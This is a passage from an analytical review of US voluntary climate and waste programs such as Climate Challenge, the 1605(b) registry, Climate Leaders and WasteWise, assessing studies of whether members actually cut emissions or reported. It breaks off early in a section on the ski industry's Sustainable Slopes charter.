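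The registry is named for section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992, in which Congress told the Department of Energy to create it. The registry collected reports but did not call for emissions cuts. In the first reports, which covered 1994, participants claimed reductions of 63 million metric tons. By 2004 they were claiming 277 million. Climate Challenge members used the registry to report their progress, so its rules matter for judging both programs.

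### What utilities pledged

Utilities' carbon dioxide emissions rose by 20% between 1990 and 1999, according to *Reported "Reductions," Rising Emissions* (2001), a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that favored binding limits. Utilities also generated more electricity over that period, and their emissions per unit of electricity fell by less than 2%.

NRDC read more than a quarter of the Climate Challenge agreements, including all those from the companies that claimed the largest reductions. Only four companies had promised to bring their total emissions back to 1990 levels or below. One of them, Cinergy, was 40% above its 1990 level by 1998. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District had promised a 30% cut and had achieved 21% by 1999, mainly by buying less coal-fired power. A third company had sold its power plants, and the fourth didn't report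 enough to show whether it had kept its promise.

Most of the other commitments were things the companies were going to do anyway. Texas Utilities promised to keep running its Comanche Peak nuclear plant. Several companies listed energy-efficiency schemes that had begun years earlier and that customers were already paying for. The contributions to industry initiatives were real but tiny. The Tennessee Valley Authority estimated that its share of a forestry program would absorb 50,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year, while its power plants emitted more than 240,000 tons a day.

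NRDC also made a rough estimate of what would have happened without the program. If all the reductions that utilities claimed for 1999 were real and due to the program, the industry's emissions per unit of electricity would otherwise have risen by 3.5% since 1990. NRDC considers such a rise unlikely, but it is possible. Heo and colleagues point out that new competition in electricity markets gave utilities a reason to burn more cheap coal. The content of the pledges is better evidence than this calculation that the program asked for little. The program could still have affected some members, and testing that requires comparing members with non-members.

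### Early and late joiners

Delmas and Montes-Sancho made that comparison for 132 large investor-owned utilities, which emitted 75% of the electricity sector's carbon dioxide. They divided the utilities into 62 early joiners, 21 late joiners and 49 that never joined. The early joiners had helped negotiate the program and signed up at a ceremony in March 1995 that Vice President Al Gore attended.

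They measured emissions in tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity from 1996 to 2000. The sample average was 0.93 tons per MWh. They first predicted each utility's likelihood of joining early, joining late or staying out, then used those predictions to explain its emissions. The table gives the estimates from their preferred model, with confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

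| Compared with non-members | Difference in tons per MWh | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All members | −0.06 | −0.35 to +0.24 |
| Early joiners | −0.49 | −0.84 to −0.13 |
| Late joiners | +0.19 | −0.24 to +0.63 |

Only the estimate for early joiners is statistically significant. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners cooperated substantively, while late joiners cooperated only symbolically and made the program as a whole ineffective.

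They attribute the difference to the pressure on each group. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association that helped create the program, and to be among the biggest sellers of electricity in their state. Late joiners resembled non-members on all of these traits. Early joiners had also invested more in air pollution controls before joining, while late joiners had invested less than non-members.

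The argument is that a prominent utility with a hostile legislature expects someone to check its promises, and must show its competitors it is serious if it wants them to follow. A late joiner can benefit from the early joiners' reputation. By October 1996 the Department of Energy was announcing that members' pledges amounted to almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally, so one more idle member would hardly have put the program at risk. But this timing fits only some of the late joiners, because seven of the 18 late agreements date from the end of 1995, well before that announcement.

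The result itself has bigger problems. The model explains the level of a utility's emissions per MWh during the program but doesn't account for the level before it, so a utility that was already cleaner in 1994 would look like a success. The statistical correction for who joined is supposed to deal with this, but some of the traits it uses to predict joining may also affect emissions directly. One is how efficiently a utility turns inputs such as labor, plant and purchased power into electricity. Delmas and Montes-Sancho themselves say this efficiency matters for environmental performance, and early joiners were more efficient than non-members. Another is political pressure. A utility in a green state might have cut its emissions even without Climate Challenge, and the cut would show up in the model as an effect of joining early.

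The size of the estimate also suggests a problem. In Delmas and Montes-Sancho's worked example, a utility emitting 0.69 tons per MWh in 1996 would emit 0.204 in 2000 if it joined early, a cut of 70% in four years. They also put the early joiners' relative reduction at 14.1%, which is more believable but does not follow from those two numbers.

The late joiners don't explain the weak overall result either. If 62 members emitted 0.49 tons less than non-members and 21 emitted 0.19 tons more, the average member should have emitted about 0.31 tons less, but the model for all members puts the difference at 0.06. The estimate depends heavily on how the model groups the members. The interval for all members is also wide enough to include a cut of more than a third, so "no overall difference" here means that the data were inconclusive.

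Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider's earlier evaluation, *Voluntary behavior by electric utilities* (2000), was less encouraging about ambitious members. It studied large utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997 and found that joining had no significant effect on emissions, and that the utilities predicted to pledge the most cut their emissions the least. The study covers only the program's first years and, by Heo and colleagues' count, 41 utilities. The program's rules may explain the result about pledges. A utility could measure its reductions against what it would have emitted without them, so a fast-growing company could pledge a large reduction and still emit more every year.

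### Fuel switching at 358 power plants

Heo and colleagues followed 358 power plants from 1990 to 2006, 225 of which belonged to utilities that joined at some point. They used a form of difference-in-differences, so a plant that was already cleaner before its owner joined would not count as a success. This avoids one weakness of the early-joiner study.

They also separated the ways in which a plant can become cleaner. Its emissions per MWh are the product of two ratios:

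CO₂ / electricity = (CO₂ / heat) × (heat / electricity).

The first ratio falls when a plant switches from coal to gas, which releases less carbon dioxide for the same heat. The second falls when the plant gets more electricity from each unit of fuel. The table shows the estimated effects of membership as a percentage of the sample average.

| Measure | During the program, 1995–2000 | Afterwards, 2001–2006 |
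|---|---|---|
| CO₂ per MWh | −2.1% (not significant) | −3.2% |
| CO₂ per unit of heat (fuel switching) | −1.1% | −1.7% |
| Heat per MWh (efficiency) | −1.1% (not significant) | −1.5% (not significant) |

Heo and colleagues conclude that members switched fuels during the program but that this lowered their emissions per MWh only after the program ended. They suggest that investments took time to have an effect, but admit that growing public concern about global warming could explain the later fall.

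The two periods differ less than that summary suggests. The estimated cut in emissions per MWh went from 2.1% to 3.2%, a small change but enough to make the estimate statistically significant. The estimate for the program years is consistent with anything from a cut of nearly 5% to a very slight increase. The efficiency gains are about as large as the gains from fuel switching but are measured less precisely. Members' plants seem to have become a few percent cleaner per MWh, perhaps because of the program, and the change seems to have started while it was running.

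Heo and colleagues also report that members' total emissions rose both during and after the program, and they attribute this to growing demand for electricity. They seem to have misread their own model, which already adjusts for how much electricity a plant generates, so growing demand can't explain the increase. The model also lets the effect of membership vary with the plant's output, and the increase they quote applies to a plant that generates one megawatt-hour a year. For a typical plant in the sample, which generated about 600,000 megawatt-hours, the same equation gives a difference of roughly 1% or less in both periods. Membership seems to have made almost no difference to total emissions.

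### Climate Wise and 1605(b) in manufacturing

Factories don't report their carbon emissions the way power plants report their fuel, so Morgenstern and colleagues studied manufacturers using confidential US Census Bureau records of what each plant spends on fuel and electricity. They matched participants' names and zip codes to these records and found 377 of the 671 Climate Wise participants, and these 377 owned 2,311 plants. They could link only 83 of the registry's 383 participants, with 1,791 plants, mainly because more than half of the organizations that reported were in the energy business, not manufacturing.

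Participants made up only about 1% of the plants in the Census records and were much larger than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been useless. Morgenstern and colleagues therefore used the propensity score matching described earlier. They calculated the scores from each plant's size, growth, energy spending and, in some versions, industry and region, then compared participants with their matches one, two and three years after the participants joined.

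They ran many versions of this comparison and looked mainly at the median difference between the pairs, which a few unusual plants can't distort. Only four of the 72 medians were larger than 5%. These results are the basis for the limits mentioned earlier, an effect of at most 10% and probably less than 5%.

For fuel, one of 36 estimates was statistically significant, which is no more than chance would produce. For electricity, six of 36 were significant. These showed that companies reporting to the registry spent 4–8% less on electricity than their matches for at least three years, while Climate Wise members spent 3–5% more, a difference that disappeared after two years.

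The Climate Wise increase is strange for a program that promoted energy efficiency. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that members may have replaced fuel burned on site with electricity, which lowers a factory's direct emissions but raises those of the power plant that supplies it. They also suggest that the matching may not have fully accounted for the faster growth of the plants that joined. They don't put much weight on the increase and conclude that Climate Wise had at most a negligible effect on emissions.

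That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, which measure spending on energy rather than emissions. A factory that switches from coal to gas may spend just as much and emit less. Some members also promised to cut other greenhouse gases, such as the nitrous oxide that chemical plants release when they make an ingredient of nylon, and those cuts would not show up in an energy bill. The analysis also counts every plant of a company that joined, including plants where nothing was supposed to change, which dilutes any measured effect, as it did in the studies of 33/50.

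The saving among registry participants, by contrast, may be overstated. The registry has no joining dates, so Morgenstern and colleagues treated the first year in which a company reported as the year it joined. If a company waited until it had a reduction to report, joining would appear to have caused that reduction. Most of these companies also belonged to other voluntary programs, which may explain some of the saving. The published version, *The performance of industrial sector voluntary climate programs* (Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih, 2011), keeps the same limits of 10% and 5%, and describes the evidence for a saving among registry participants as stronger than the evidence for an increase among Climate Wise participants. It concludes that such programs are unlikely to produce steep cuts.

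### What companies told the registry

Companies could choose almost everything about how they reported to the registry. A company could report on its whole business or only on particular projects, and it set the boundaries of both. It could compare its emissions with those of a past year or with an estimate of what they would have been without the project. It could report a fall in total emissions or in emissions per unit of output, and it could also count cuts made by its customers or carbon stored in trees.

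A company could therefore report only its successes. NRDC took the figures below, in millions of short tons of carbon dioxide, from the companies' own reports.

| Company | Reduction claimed for 1999 | Change in emissions, 1990–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority | 28.4 | +5.9 |
| FPL Group | 18.3 | +24.9 |
| Duke Energy | 14.5 | +10.0 |
| FirstEnergy | 11.5 | −8.7 |
| Niagara Mohawk | 10.7 | −10.7 |
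| Southern Company | 5.0 | +20.9 |
| Entergy | 4.1 | +27.5 |

About 70% of the reductions that utilities claimed for 1999 came from the normal operation of nuclear plants, and another 10% came from what the companies called routine maintenance. Even Niagara Mohawk's matching figures don't reflect an environmental improvement. The company had to sell its power plants when New York restructured its electricity market, and in its report it attributed the reduction to the restructuring. The plants presumably kept emitting under new owners.

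NRDC picked the companies with the largest claims, so its table can't show what was typical. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared reported reductions with actual emissions for electric utilities in general. As a group, the utilities that reported to the registry claimed reductions while their emissions rose, whereas those that didn't report reduced their emissions. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on a utility's emissions per unit of electricity, so the rise among participants may reflect growing sales more than dirtier production.

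In a later paper they looked at individual companies. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, studied 54 utilities that reported between 1995 and 2003. They calculated each one's actual emissions from the fuel it burned, which utilities must disclose to federal regulators in a form that a company officer signs and an accountant certifies, with penalties for false statements. Their measure of exaggeration was

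*X* = (*R* − *A*) / *R*,

where *R* is the reduction the company reported and *A* is the actual one. An honest report gives zero. A company that reported a cut of 10 while its emissions rose by 5 would score (10 + 5) / 10 = 1.5, and one that reported a cut of 10 after really cutting 15 would score −0.5.

Many companies exaggerated, as expected, but many others reported smaller cuts than they had made. Kim and Lyon call this underreporting "brownwash" and think these companies were worried about how their shareholders would react. They cite stock-market studies in which share prices fell by about 1% after firms announced voluntary emission cuts. In line with this, utilities in newly competitive markets tended to understate their cuts, especially when their profits were low. Growing utilities tended to exaggerate, which Kim and Lyon put down to their need for permits and goodwill from regulators.

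Some of this apparent exaggeration may come from the measure rather than from strategy. Suppose a utility improves a plant and saves 10 tons, while growth in demand adds 15 tons elsewhere. It can truthfully report the 10 tons as a project and still score 1.5. A growing company will nearly always look like an exaggerator on this measure. Whether it misled anyone depends on whether readers took its report to be about one project or the whole company. Either way, the reported totals did not show what was happening to the industry's emissions, and Kim and Lyon could discover this only because a separate law made utilities disclose their fuel use.

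President Bush asked in 2002 for a registry reliable enough to support credits under a future emissions trading system, and new rules in 2006 reduced some of the flexibility. But Congress cut the budget, and the registry has been suspended since 2011. In 2025 the Department of Energy proposed to rescind the 2006 rules on reporting, certification and independent verification, according to *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025). Lewis wrote the comments for a free-market think tank that supports the proposal.

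### Did Climate Challenge lack a regulatory threat?

According to Morgenstern and colleagues, Welch and colleagues blamed the poor results of Climate Challenge on the lack of even a tacit threat of regulation, which they thought 33/50 had. This explanation seems puzzling at first, because the program's whole purpose was to head off regulation. In 1993 the Clinton administration was looking into a system of tradable emission limits, and utilities knew they would be an obvious target. According to an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells, the industry expected to be first in line for any rules, so it wanted the voluntary program to succeed. The Department of Energy said on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

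But fearing eventual regulation is different from facing a credible prospect of rules if voluntary efforts fall short. Congress had just refused to tax energy, and Heo and colleagues judge that binding limits on carbon dioxide were unlikely in the near term. Congress was even reluctant to fund the voluntary program, and the Department of Energy had trouble keeping its side of the agreements. *Climate Change Activities in the United States* (2004), from the climate policy think tank C2ES, counts seven climate-related proposals in Congress in 1997–98, 25 in 1999–2000 and more than 80 in 2001–02. The count is a crude gauge because it includes proposals that would not have limited emissions, but congressional interest seems to have grown mostly after utilities had made their pledges.

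Later events also suggest that the threat was weak. Utilities missed the 1990 target by a wide margin, and the government responded with more voluntary programs. The Los Angeles Times' *13 Industries Set Emissions Targets as Part of Bush Initiative* reported that electric utilities were among the industries that made new pledges to the Bush administration in 2003. The president of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change called Bush's goal "just business as usual". Utilities could not have foreseen this response in 1995, but they could see that nobody had said what would happen if they missed the target.

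The limited prospect of regulation may have encouraged companies to report cuts more than to make them. The Department of Energy suggested that members might get credit for their reductions under future rules. This gave a utility that had already cut its emissions, or was about to for other reasons, an incentive to report the cut, which it could do cheaply and without any new effort. That would explain why companies registered the output of nuclear plants they were running anyway.

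Researchers disagree about which companies were under pressure. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's early joiners fit the idea that the utilities under the most pressure did the most, though there are doubts about how much they really cut. Heo and colleagues used the same environmental voting scores and found that plants in greener states were less likely to take part, and they suggest that these plants were too busy complying with mandatory rules. Kim and Lyon found that participants in the registry tended to face strong regulatory pressure, but that pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to take part, perhaps because those groups saw the registry as greenwash.

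Morgenstern and colleagues attribute the weak results to cost rather than politics. Before the 1980s most factories had paid little attention to their toxic waste, so the 33/50 program could expose cheap ways to reduce it. Energy has always cost money, so firms had already made many of the easy savings. There was also no practical filter for carbon dioxide in the 1990s, so firms had to burn less fuel or switch to a different one. On this account, a voluntary climate program would have achieved little even with a stronger threat behind it, because the remaining cuts were expensive. A stronger threat might still have made those cuts worthwhile, but none of these three programs had one, so their results can't show whether politics or cost mattered more.

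## Climate Leaders and WasteWise: members without goals or reports

Checking whether members did what they agreed to do is easier than measuring a program's effect on emissions. Auditors and researchers checked members of two EPA programs: Climate Leaders, in which companies agreed to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and set a goal for cutting them, and WasteWise, in which organizations agreed to reduce their waste and report the results. Many members of each program had not taken these steps, and the EPA had not expelled any of them for it.

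### What Climate Leaders asked for

The EPA launched Climate Leaders in February 2002 with 11 companies. The Bush administration promoted such voluntary programs as an alternative to mandatory cuts. It also set a national goal to cut emissions intensity, or emissions per dollar of economic output, by 18% between 2002 and 2012. That goal was modest, according to *Climate Change* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Government forecasters had expected intensity to fall by 14% without any new policy. By 2006 they expected a 17% drop, mainly because energy prices had risen, and they expected total emissions to grow by 14%.

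To join, a company filled in a one-page agreement and paid no fee, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions*. It then had four things to do:

- add up the whole company's emissions of six greenhouse gases in a base year (the inventory);
- write a plan for collecting and checking these data;
- agree with the EPA on a goal for cutting emissions over five to ten years;
- report its emissions and progress every year.

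The EPA expected the inventory and the plan within about a year and the goal within two. It gave each member publicity and up to 80 hours of free technical help. Members could, with the EPA's approval, put the program's logo on their websites and marketing material as soon as they joined, so a company could present itself as a climate leader before it had measured its emissions.

Climate Leaders had stricter rules than Climate Challenge or the 1605(b) registry. A goal had to cover at least all of a company's US operations, so a company could not report only a few successful projects. The base year had to be the most recent one with data, so companies could not claim cuts made long before they joined. The EPA compared each proposed goal with a forecast for the company's industry and expected the goal to be markedly better. It also watched for companies that cut emissions only by shrinking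 or outsourcing. Either the EPA or an outside verifier reviewed the inventory and visited at least one site. But most of these safeguards mattered only once a company had set a goal.

### How far members had got by 2005

The program had 74 members in November 2005, when GAO counted how many had completed each step.

| Step | Members |
|---|---|
| Submitted a base-year inventory | 61 |
| Submitted a draft data plan | 60 |
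| Set a goal | 38 |
| Had a final inventory, approved by the EPA | 11 |
| Had a final inventory and had reported annual data through 2004 | 10 |

Of the 36 members without a goal, 18 were among the 23 companies that joined in 2004 or 2005, and most of those 18 were not yet late. The companies that joined earlier are a fairer test. Of the 35 that joined in 2002, 13 still had no goal about three years later. Five of the 16 that joined in 2003 also had none. In total, 18 of the 51 earlier members, or 35%, had no goal. Six of those 18 had not begun to negotiate one because their inventories were not final.

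Some members had good reasons for being slow. The EPA did not finish its own reporting guidelines until April 2004. Some companies did not know how to make an inventory when they joined, and others had complicated structures or needed approval from senior managers. One was fighting a lawsuit that would affect its future emissions, and another disagreed with the EPA about whether one type of emission counted. The audit therefore shows that many members were slow, but not how many were free-riding.

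Slow members faced no penalty, however. The EPA had no written policy on members that fell behind. Officials said they could call or write to a company, or remove it from the program, but they had never removed one for lack of progress. They thought it was better for the environment to keep working with companies that were making a good-faith effort. GAO recommended that the EPA write down what would happen to members that missed deadlines. The EPA's reply listed the program's accomplishments but did not comment on the recommendation.

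The same audit covered Climate VISION, a sister program for trade associations run by the Department of Energy. Of its 15 groups, 14 had a numerical goal when they joined. But the department generally did not negotiate the terms, and nine of the 14 said meeting their goals would depend on something from the government in return, such as tax incentives or lighter regulation. The cement industry's goal, a 10% cut in emissions per unit of output, ran from 1990 to 2020, so 13 of the 30 years had passed before the program began. Requiring a goal at the start avoids the delays seen in Climate Leaders, but it doesn't ensure that the goals are demanding.

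### Two goals that cannot be compared

Of the 38 Climate Leaders members with goals, 19 promised to cut their total emissions, 18 promised to cut emissions intensity, and one promised both. Cinergy, an electric utility, pledged to reduce its total US emissions by 5% between 2000 and 2010. The drug company Pfizer pledged to reduce its worldwide emissions per dollar of revenue by 35% between 2000 and 2007. Whether Pfizer's goal was more ambitious than Cinergy's depends on how fast each company grew, even though Pfizer's percentage was seven times as large.

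If a company cuts its intensity by a fraction *r* while its output grows by a fraction *g*, its total emissions change by (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) − 1. The table applies this formula to the two goals, using invented growth rates. Output means electricity for Cinergy and revenue for Pfizer.

| Growth over the goal period | Cinergy: total emissions | Cinergy: emissions per unit | Pfizer: total emissions | Pfizer: emissions per dollar |
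|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5% | −5% | −35% | −35% |
| 20% | −5% | −21% | −22% | −35% |
| 54% | −5% | −38% | 0% | −35% |
| 80% | −5% | −47% | +17% | −35% |

If its revenue grew 54%, or a little over 6% a year, Pfizer could meet its goal without reducing its total emissions. Higher drug prices would also help, since they raise revenue without changing factory emissions. The EPA generally preferred goals in physical units, such as emissions per ton of steel, and wanted companies that used dollars to adjust for inflation. The two goals also cover different periods and different parts of the world.

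Climate Leaders let Cinergy use 2000 as its base year, whatever it had promised under Climate Challenge. The rule that stopped companies from claiming credit for earlier cuts also meant that earlier increases didn't count against them. If Cinergy's emissions in 2000 were still 40% above their 1990 level, as they had been in 1998, a 5% cut would leave them 33% above it.

The EPA answered that companies have different sources of emissions and different opportunities to cut them, so identical goals would make no sense. It said it had checked each goal against an industry benchmark and approved it as aggressive. That is a reasonable way to set goals, but outsiders can learn little from the percentages alone. They have to trust the benchmark, which depends on a forecast. The national forecast changed from 14% to 17% in four years, so a demanding goal can quickly become an easy one.

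### How investors reacted

Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, found that share prices fell when companies joined. If investors had thought of membership as free publicity, prices should have stayed level or risen slightly. The researchers used each company's share prices from the previous year to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far the actual return around the announcement differed from that prediction. They dropped 78 announcements that coincided with other important company news.

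Over the three days around the announcement, the shares of 58 companies that joined Climate Leaders fell an average of 1.0% relative to the prediction, with 39 of the 58 falling. When members later announced a specific goal, their shares fell an average of another 1.1%, though this estimate covers only 16 companies. The shares of companies that endorsed the principles of Ceres, a network of environmental and public interest groups, did not change significantly. Those principles are general commitments without numerical targets, so investors may have expected them to cost less. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn conclude that investors expected Climate Leaders to impose significant costs on its members.

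This is some evidence against the view that membership was purely symbolic, but it is weaker than it looks. The figures reasonably leave out announcements from the fall of 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices extremely volatile. Across all announcements, including those about Ceres, the average fall is 0.73% without that period and a statistically insignificant 0.20% with it. The excluded announcements must have come with an average gain of nearly 3%. The result is also weakest for the early members, the ones that GAO audited. The 22 companies in the sample that joined between 2002 and 2005 saw an average fall of 0.7%, which is not significant either.

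Even if the fall is real, it may not measure the cost of cutting emissions. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn put the average loss in market value at $3 billion per company. The EPA estimated in 2005 that the first 35 members with goals would together avoid emissions equal to 8 million metric tons of carbon a year, or about 0.8 million tons of carbon dioxide per member. Over ten years, a $3 billion loss would be more than $350 for each ton avoided. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of companies differ and a few very large companies dominate the average loss, but the loss seems too large to reflect the cost of the cuts alone.

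Investors may also have taken joining as a sign that managers were putting other aims ahead of profit. The shares of companies whose rules limited shareholders' power fell further, and these companies seemed more likely to join. Companies also seemed more likely to join if they faced more shareholder resolutions about climate change, or if they already had a better record in areas such as pollution prevention and clean energy. The link with better records suggests that Climate Leaders did not mainly attract poor performers seeking a better reputation. But it also means that members might have cut their emissions more than other companies even without the program.

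### No good evidence on emissions

No rigorous study seems to have tested whether Climate Leaders reduced its members' emissions. The EPA's published estimates were projections of what members would save if they met their goals. In 2005 it estimated 8 million tons of carbon a year, less than half of 1% of US emissions. A later estimate, in the EPA's *Benefits of Partnership*, was more than 11 million. Neither figure shows what members actually did or what they would have done without the program. By early 2006, five members had met their goals, according to the EPA.

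GAO warned that the effect of Climate Leaders would be hard to isolate. Sixty of the 74 members also belonged to at least one other voluntary EPA program, and IBM belonged to 11 others, so the same emissions cut could be counted under several programs. It could also be counted under Climate VISION if the company belonged to a participating trade association. Rising energy prices also gave companies a reason to use less fuel, whether or not they had joined the program.

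In most industries, researchers also could not compare members with non-members, because no federal rule required companies in general to report their greenhouse gas emissions until 2010. Electric utilities were an exception, and ten of them belonged to Climate Leaders. Their plants produced about 18% of the carbon dioxide from US power generation in 2000. Researchers could have compared these plants with those of non-members, as Heo and colleagues did for Climate Challenge.

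### Learning to measure

For *Lessons Learned from EPA's Climate Leaders Program*, Futran (2011) interviewed nine representatives of member companies and four EPA employees. The representatives said their companies had benefited from the free technical help, the standard method for counting emissions and the chance to prepare for regulation. Some thought the program gathered information about emissions better than regulation would, because regulators would concentrate on catching offenders. The EPA ran the program with about four full-time staff.

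GAO's figures partly support this view. Although some members had started without knowing how to make an inventory, far more had submitted one than had set a goal. According to an EPA official, a company's first inventory usually covered about 95% of its emissions, and site visits mostly found small omissions, such as propane burned by forklifts. Companies that had already made an inventory were presumably better prepared when the first mandatory reporting rule took effect in January 2010.

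That September, the EPA announced that it would phase out its Climate Leaders services over the following year. It cited the new rule and state and private programs that could take over, according to FM Link's *EPA to transition Climate Leaders to state or private sector programs* (2010). Members learned of the decision a month before their annual meeting, and some told Futran that they had kept their plane tickets so they could "yell at EPA in person". The agency continued to help companies measure their emissions, and its *Voluntary Energy and Climate Programs* describes a later Center for Corporate Climate Leadership as a resource center for this purpose.

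The interviews can't show how much of what members learned was due to the program. The interviewees were people who had answered an email, and most of the companies were large and profitable and already had environmental staff. The EPA also based its method for counting emissions on one that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development had developed, so a company could have learned to measure them without joining. Nobody seems to have checked whether members coped better with mandatory reporting than similar companies that had stayed out. Still, measurement is the step most members took, and the EPA supported it with staff time as well as publicity.

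### Weak data in 11 other programs

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reduction Programs Have Limited Potential* (2008) covered WasteWise and ten smaller voluntary programs, but not Climate Leaders. Most of the smaller programs targeted a single source of emissions, such as landfills, coal mines, farm manure, aluminum smelters or semiconductor factories. The office, which is the agency's internal watchdog, chose programs that could supply results for 2003 to 2005, so their data were probably no worse than average.

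Even so, it found weaknesses in the data of eight of the 11. Members' reports were often incomplete, and nobody verified them. Semiconductor companies sent their figures through a third party that removed the names, so the EPA could not check any one company's claim. None of the written agreements between the EPA and its partners set any consequence for failing to report. Program managers said stricter requirements would drive members away. The EPA agreed to review how it dealt with members that did not report, and said it was already drafting the mandatory reporting rule, which Congress had ordered in a December 2007 spending law.

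The office also concluded that these programs were unlikely to cut more than 19% of the emissions projected for their industries in 2010. It based this limit on EPA estimates of how much each industry could cut at a given cost, not on what the programs achieved. The estimates covered only nine of the programs, and WasteWise was not one of them.

| Net cost per ton of CO₂ equivalent | Share of projected 2010 emissions that industry could cut |
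|---|---|
| $0 | 19% |
| $15 | 43% |
| $30 | 48% |
| $45 | 62% |
| $60 | 70% |

The 19% is the share that companies could cut at no net cost. In the first section's model, the ceiling assumes that *pL*, the expected loss from exposure, is zero, so companies make only the cuts that pay for themselves. This assumption seems fair for programs that neither checked members' claims nor penalized silence. A program with a real penalty might exceed the ceiling, while one whose members overlook cheap savings would fall short of it.

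Coal mines could cut 49% of their emissions at no net cost. Magnesium producers could cut none at no net cost, but almost 98% at $15 a ton. By these estimates, a program that offers only advice and recognition is poorly suited to magnesium, where a small charge or subsidy would eliminate nearly all emissions. Because the nine programs' industries emit relatively little, reaching the full 19% would have lowered total US emissions by only a little over 1%.

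Small programs got a larger share of their members to report. The aluminum program had seven partners in 2006, and all of its partners reported. WasteWise had 1,900 partners that year, and the office found that only 12% of its partners reported. Olson's theory would predict this, since a silent member is much easier to notice in a group of seven. But the aluminum companies also shared one industry and one kind of emission, which makes reporting simpler.

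### Who reported to WasteWise

The EPA created WasteWise in 1994 to reduce municipal solid waste, the ordinary trash from businesses and other organizations. Partners register with one form, set their own goals for preventing waste, recycling and buying recycled products with a second, and report their progress each year with a third. Membership is free and comes with technical advice and a chance to win awards. Partners can advertise their membership whether or not they report.

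Most WasteWise members did not report. *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) gives the number that reported in 1999 as about 150, or roughly 20%. But the member list that the EPA gave Delmas and Keller that December had 947 names, which would make the share 16%. The EPA had not removed any member for failing to report. Membership had doubled by 2006, so the later figure of 12% does not necessarily mean that fewer organizations were reporting. The program may have grown mainly by adding members that did not report.

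To find out what distinguished the members that reported, Delmas and Keller sent a questionnaire to all 947 members, and 106 answered. They asked why each organization had joined, how much its chief executive or president supported the program, and what experience it had managing waste. They then used a probit model to estimate how each trait changed the probability that an organization filled in the annual report.

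The table converts their main estimates into probabilities. It starts from an organization with a 61% chance of reporting, the average among respondents, and changes one trait at a time. The two motives each change by one standard deviation, a typical difference between respondents.

| Change in one trait | Chance of reporting |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Joined more to improve relations with the EPA and learn about waste reduction | 78% |
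| Joined more because membership was free | 42% |
| One step more support from the top, on a four-step scale | 76% |
| Already in waste programs at one more level of government | 46% |
| Joined in 1999 instead of 1994 | 4% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. A wish to save money or to impress employees and the local community made no significant difference, and neither did organization size. Delmas and Keller argue that partners that wanted to please the EPA had to report, because the agency knew who had done so. Neighbors and employees could not easily check, so membership alone was enough to impress them. Delmas and Keller identified six objectives for joining, and partners could achieve four of them without reporting.

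The explanation is plausible, but the survey can't fully separate the motives. Answers about pleasing the EPA and about learning to reduce waste were so closely related that Delmas and Keller combined them into one measure, so either motive could explain the result. They suggest that organizations in other waste programs reported less because they had learned how loosely such programs enforce their rules. But those organizations may instead have been tired of filling in similar forms for several agencies.

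The result for late joiners is the least convincing. Delmas and Keller argue that newcomers saw that members could skip reports without consequences and did the same, much as Delmas and Montes-Sancho later argued about late joiners in Climate Challenge. But only the estimate for organizations that joined in 1999 is significant. Those that joined in 1995, 1997 or 1998 were about as likely to report as those that joined in 1994, and those that joined in 1996 were, if anything, more likely to. The survey went out in December 1999 and January 2000, when those that joined in 1999 had been members for about a year at most. Many of them may not yet have been due to file their first annual report.

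The sample is also far from representative. Sixty-four of the 106 respondents said that they reported, and only one of those claims conflicted with EPA records. If about 150 members reported in total, more than 40% of reporting members answered the survey, compared with about 5% of nonreporting members. Those nonreporting respondents were probably more engaged than most nonreporting members. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees made up 32% of respondents but only 16% of members. Delmas and Keller call their results suggestive rather than definitive.

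Reporting is also only a rough sign of whether a partner did anything about its waste. A partner could recycle a great deal without reporting it, or submit a flattering report that nobody checked. Delmas and Keller count failure to report as free-riding because members had a duty to report, but they have no data on how much waste any partner produced.

Delmas and Keller suggest several ways to get more partners to report. The EPA could publish the names of those that report and those that don't, or it could penalize those that don't. A membership fee would deter some free-riders, but others might pay it and still do nothing, and organizations short of money might not join. Because stricter rules could drive members away, they also suggest that the program could have several levels of membership, so that anyone could join but the best performers would get more of the benefits.

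## Sustainable Slopes: the ski industry's environmental charter

In June 2000 the National Ski Areas Association, the trade association for US ski resorts, published an environmental charter and invited every resort to endorse it. The EPA and other agencies backed the program, called Sustainable Slopes, but the industry wrote the terms. Conservation groups began grading western resorts the same year, so researchers could compare members with non-members using ratings the industry did not control. Members scored no better overall, and in the first study they scored worse. The industry objected that the grades mostly measured expansion, which the charter did not limit.

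### What resorts agreed to

The charter has principles on 21 topics, from snowmaking and wastewater to wildlife and traffic. Most are aims without a number or deadline, such as "Reduce energy use in lift operations". Some apply only "where possible" or "as feasible". The principle on water quality is to "meet or exceed" existing requirements, so a resort can satisfy it by obeying the law.

Each principle comes with a list of options, such as installing low-flow taps, buying wind power, running shuttle buses or joining WasteWise. Resorts can choose among them, because the association intended the principles as guidance, "not a list of requirements that must be applied in every situation". It also added a footnote meant to stop anyone from using the principles against a resort in court.

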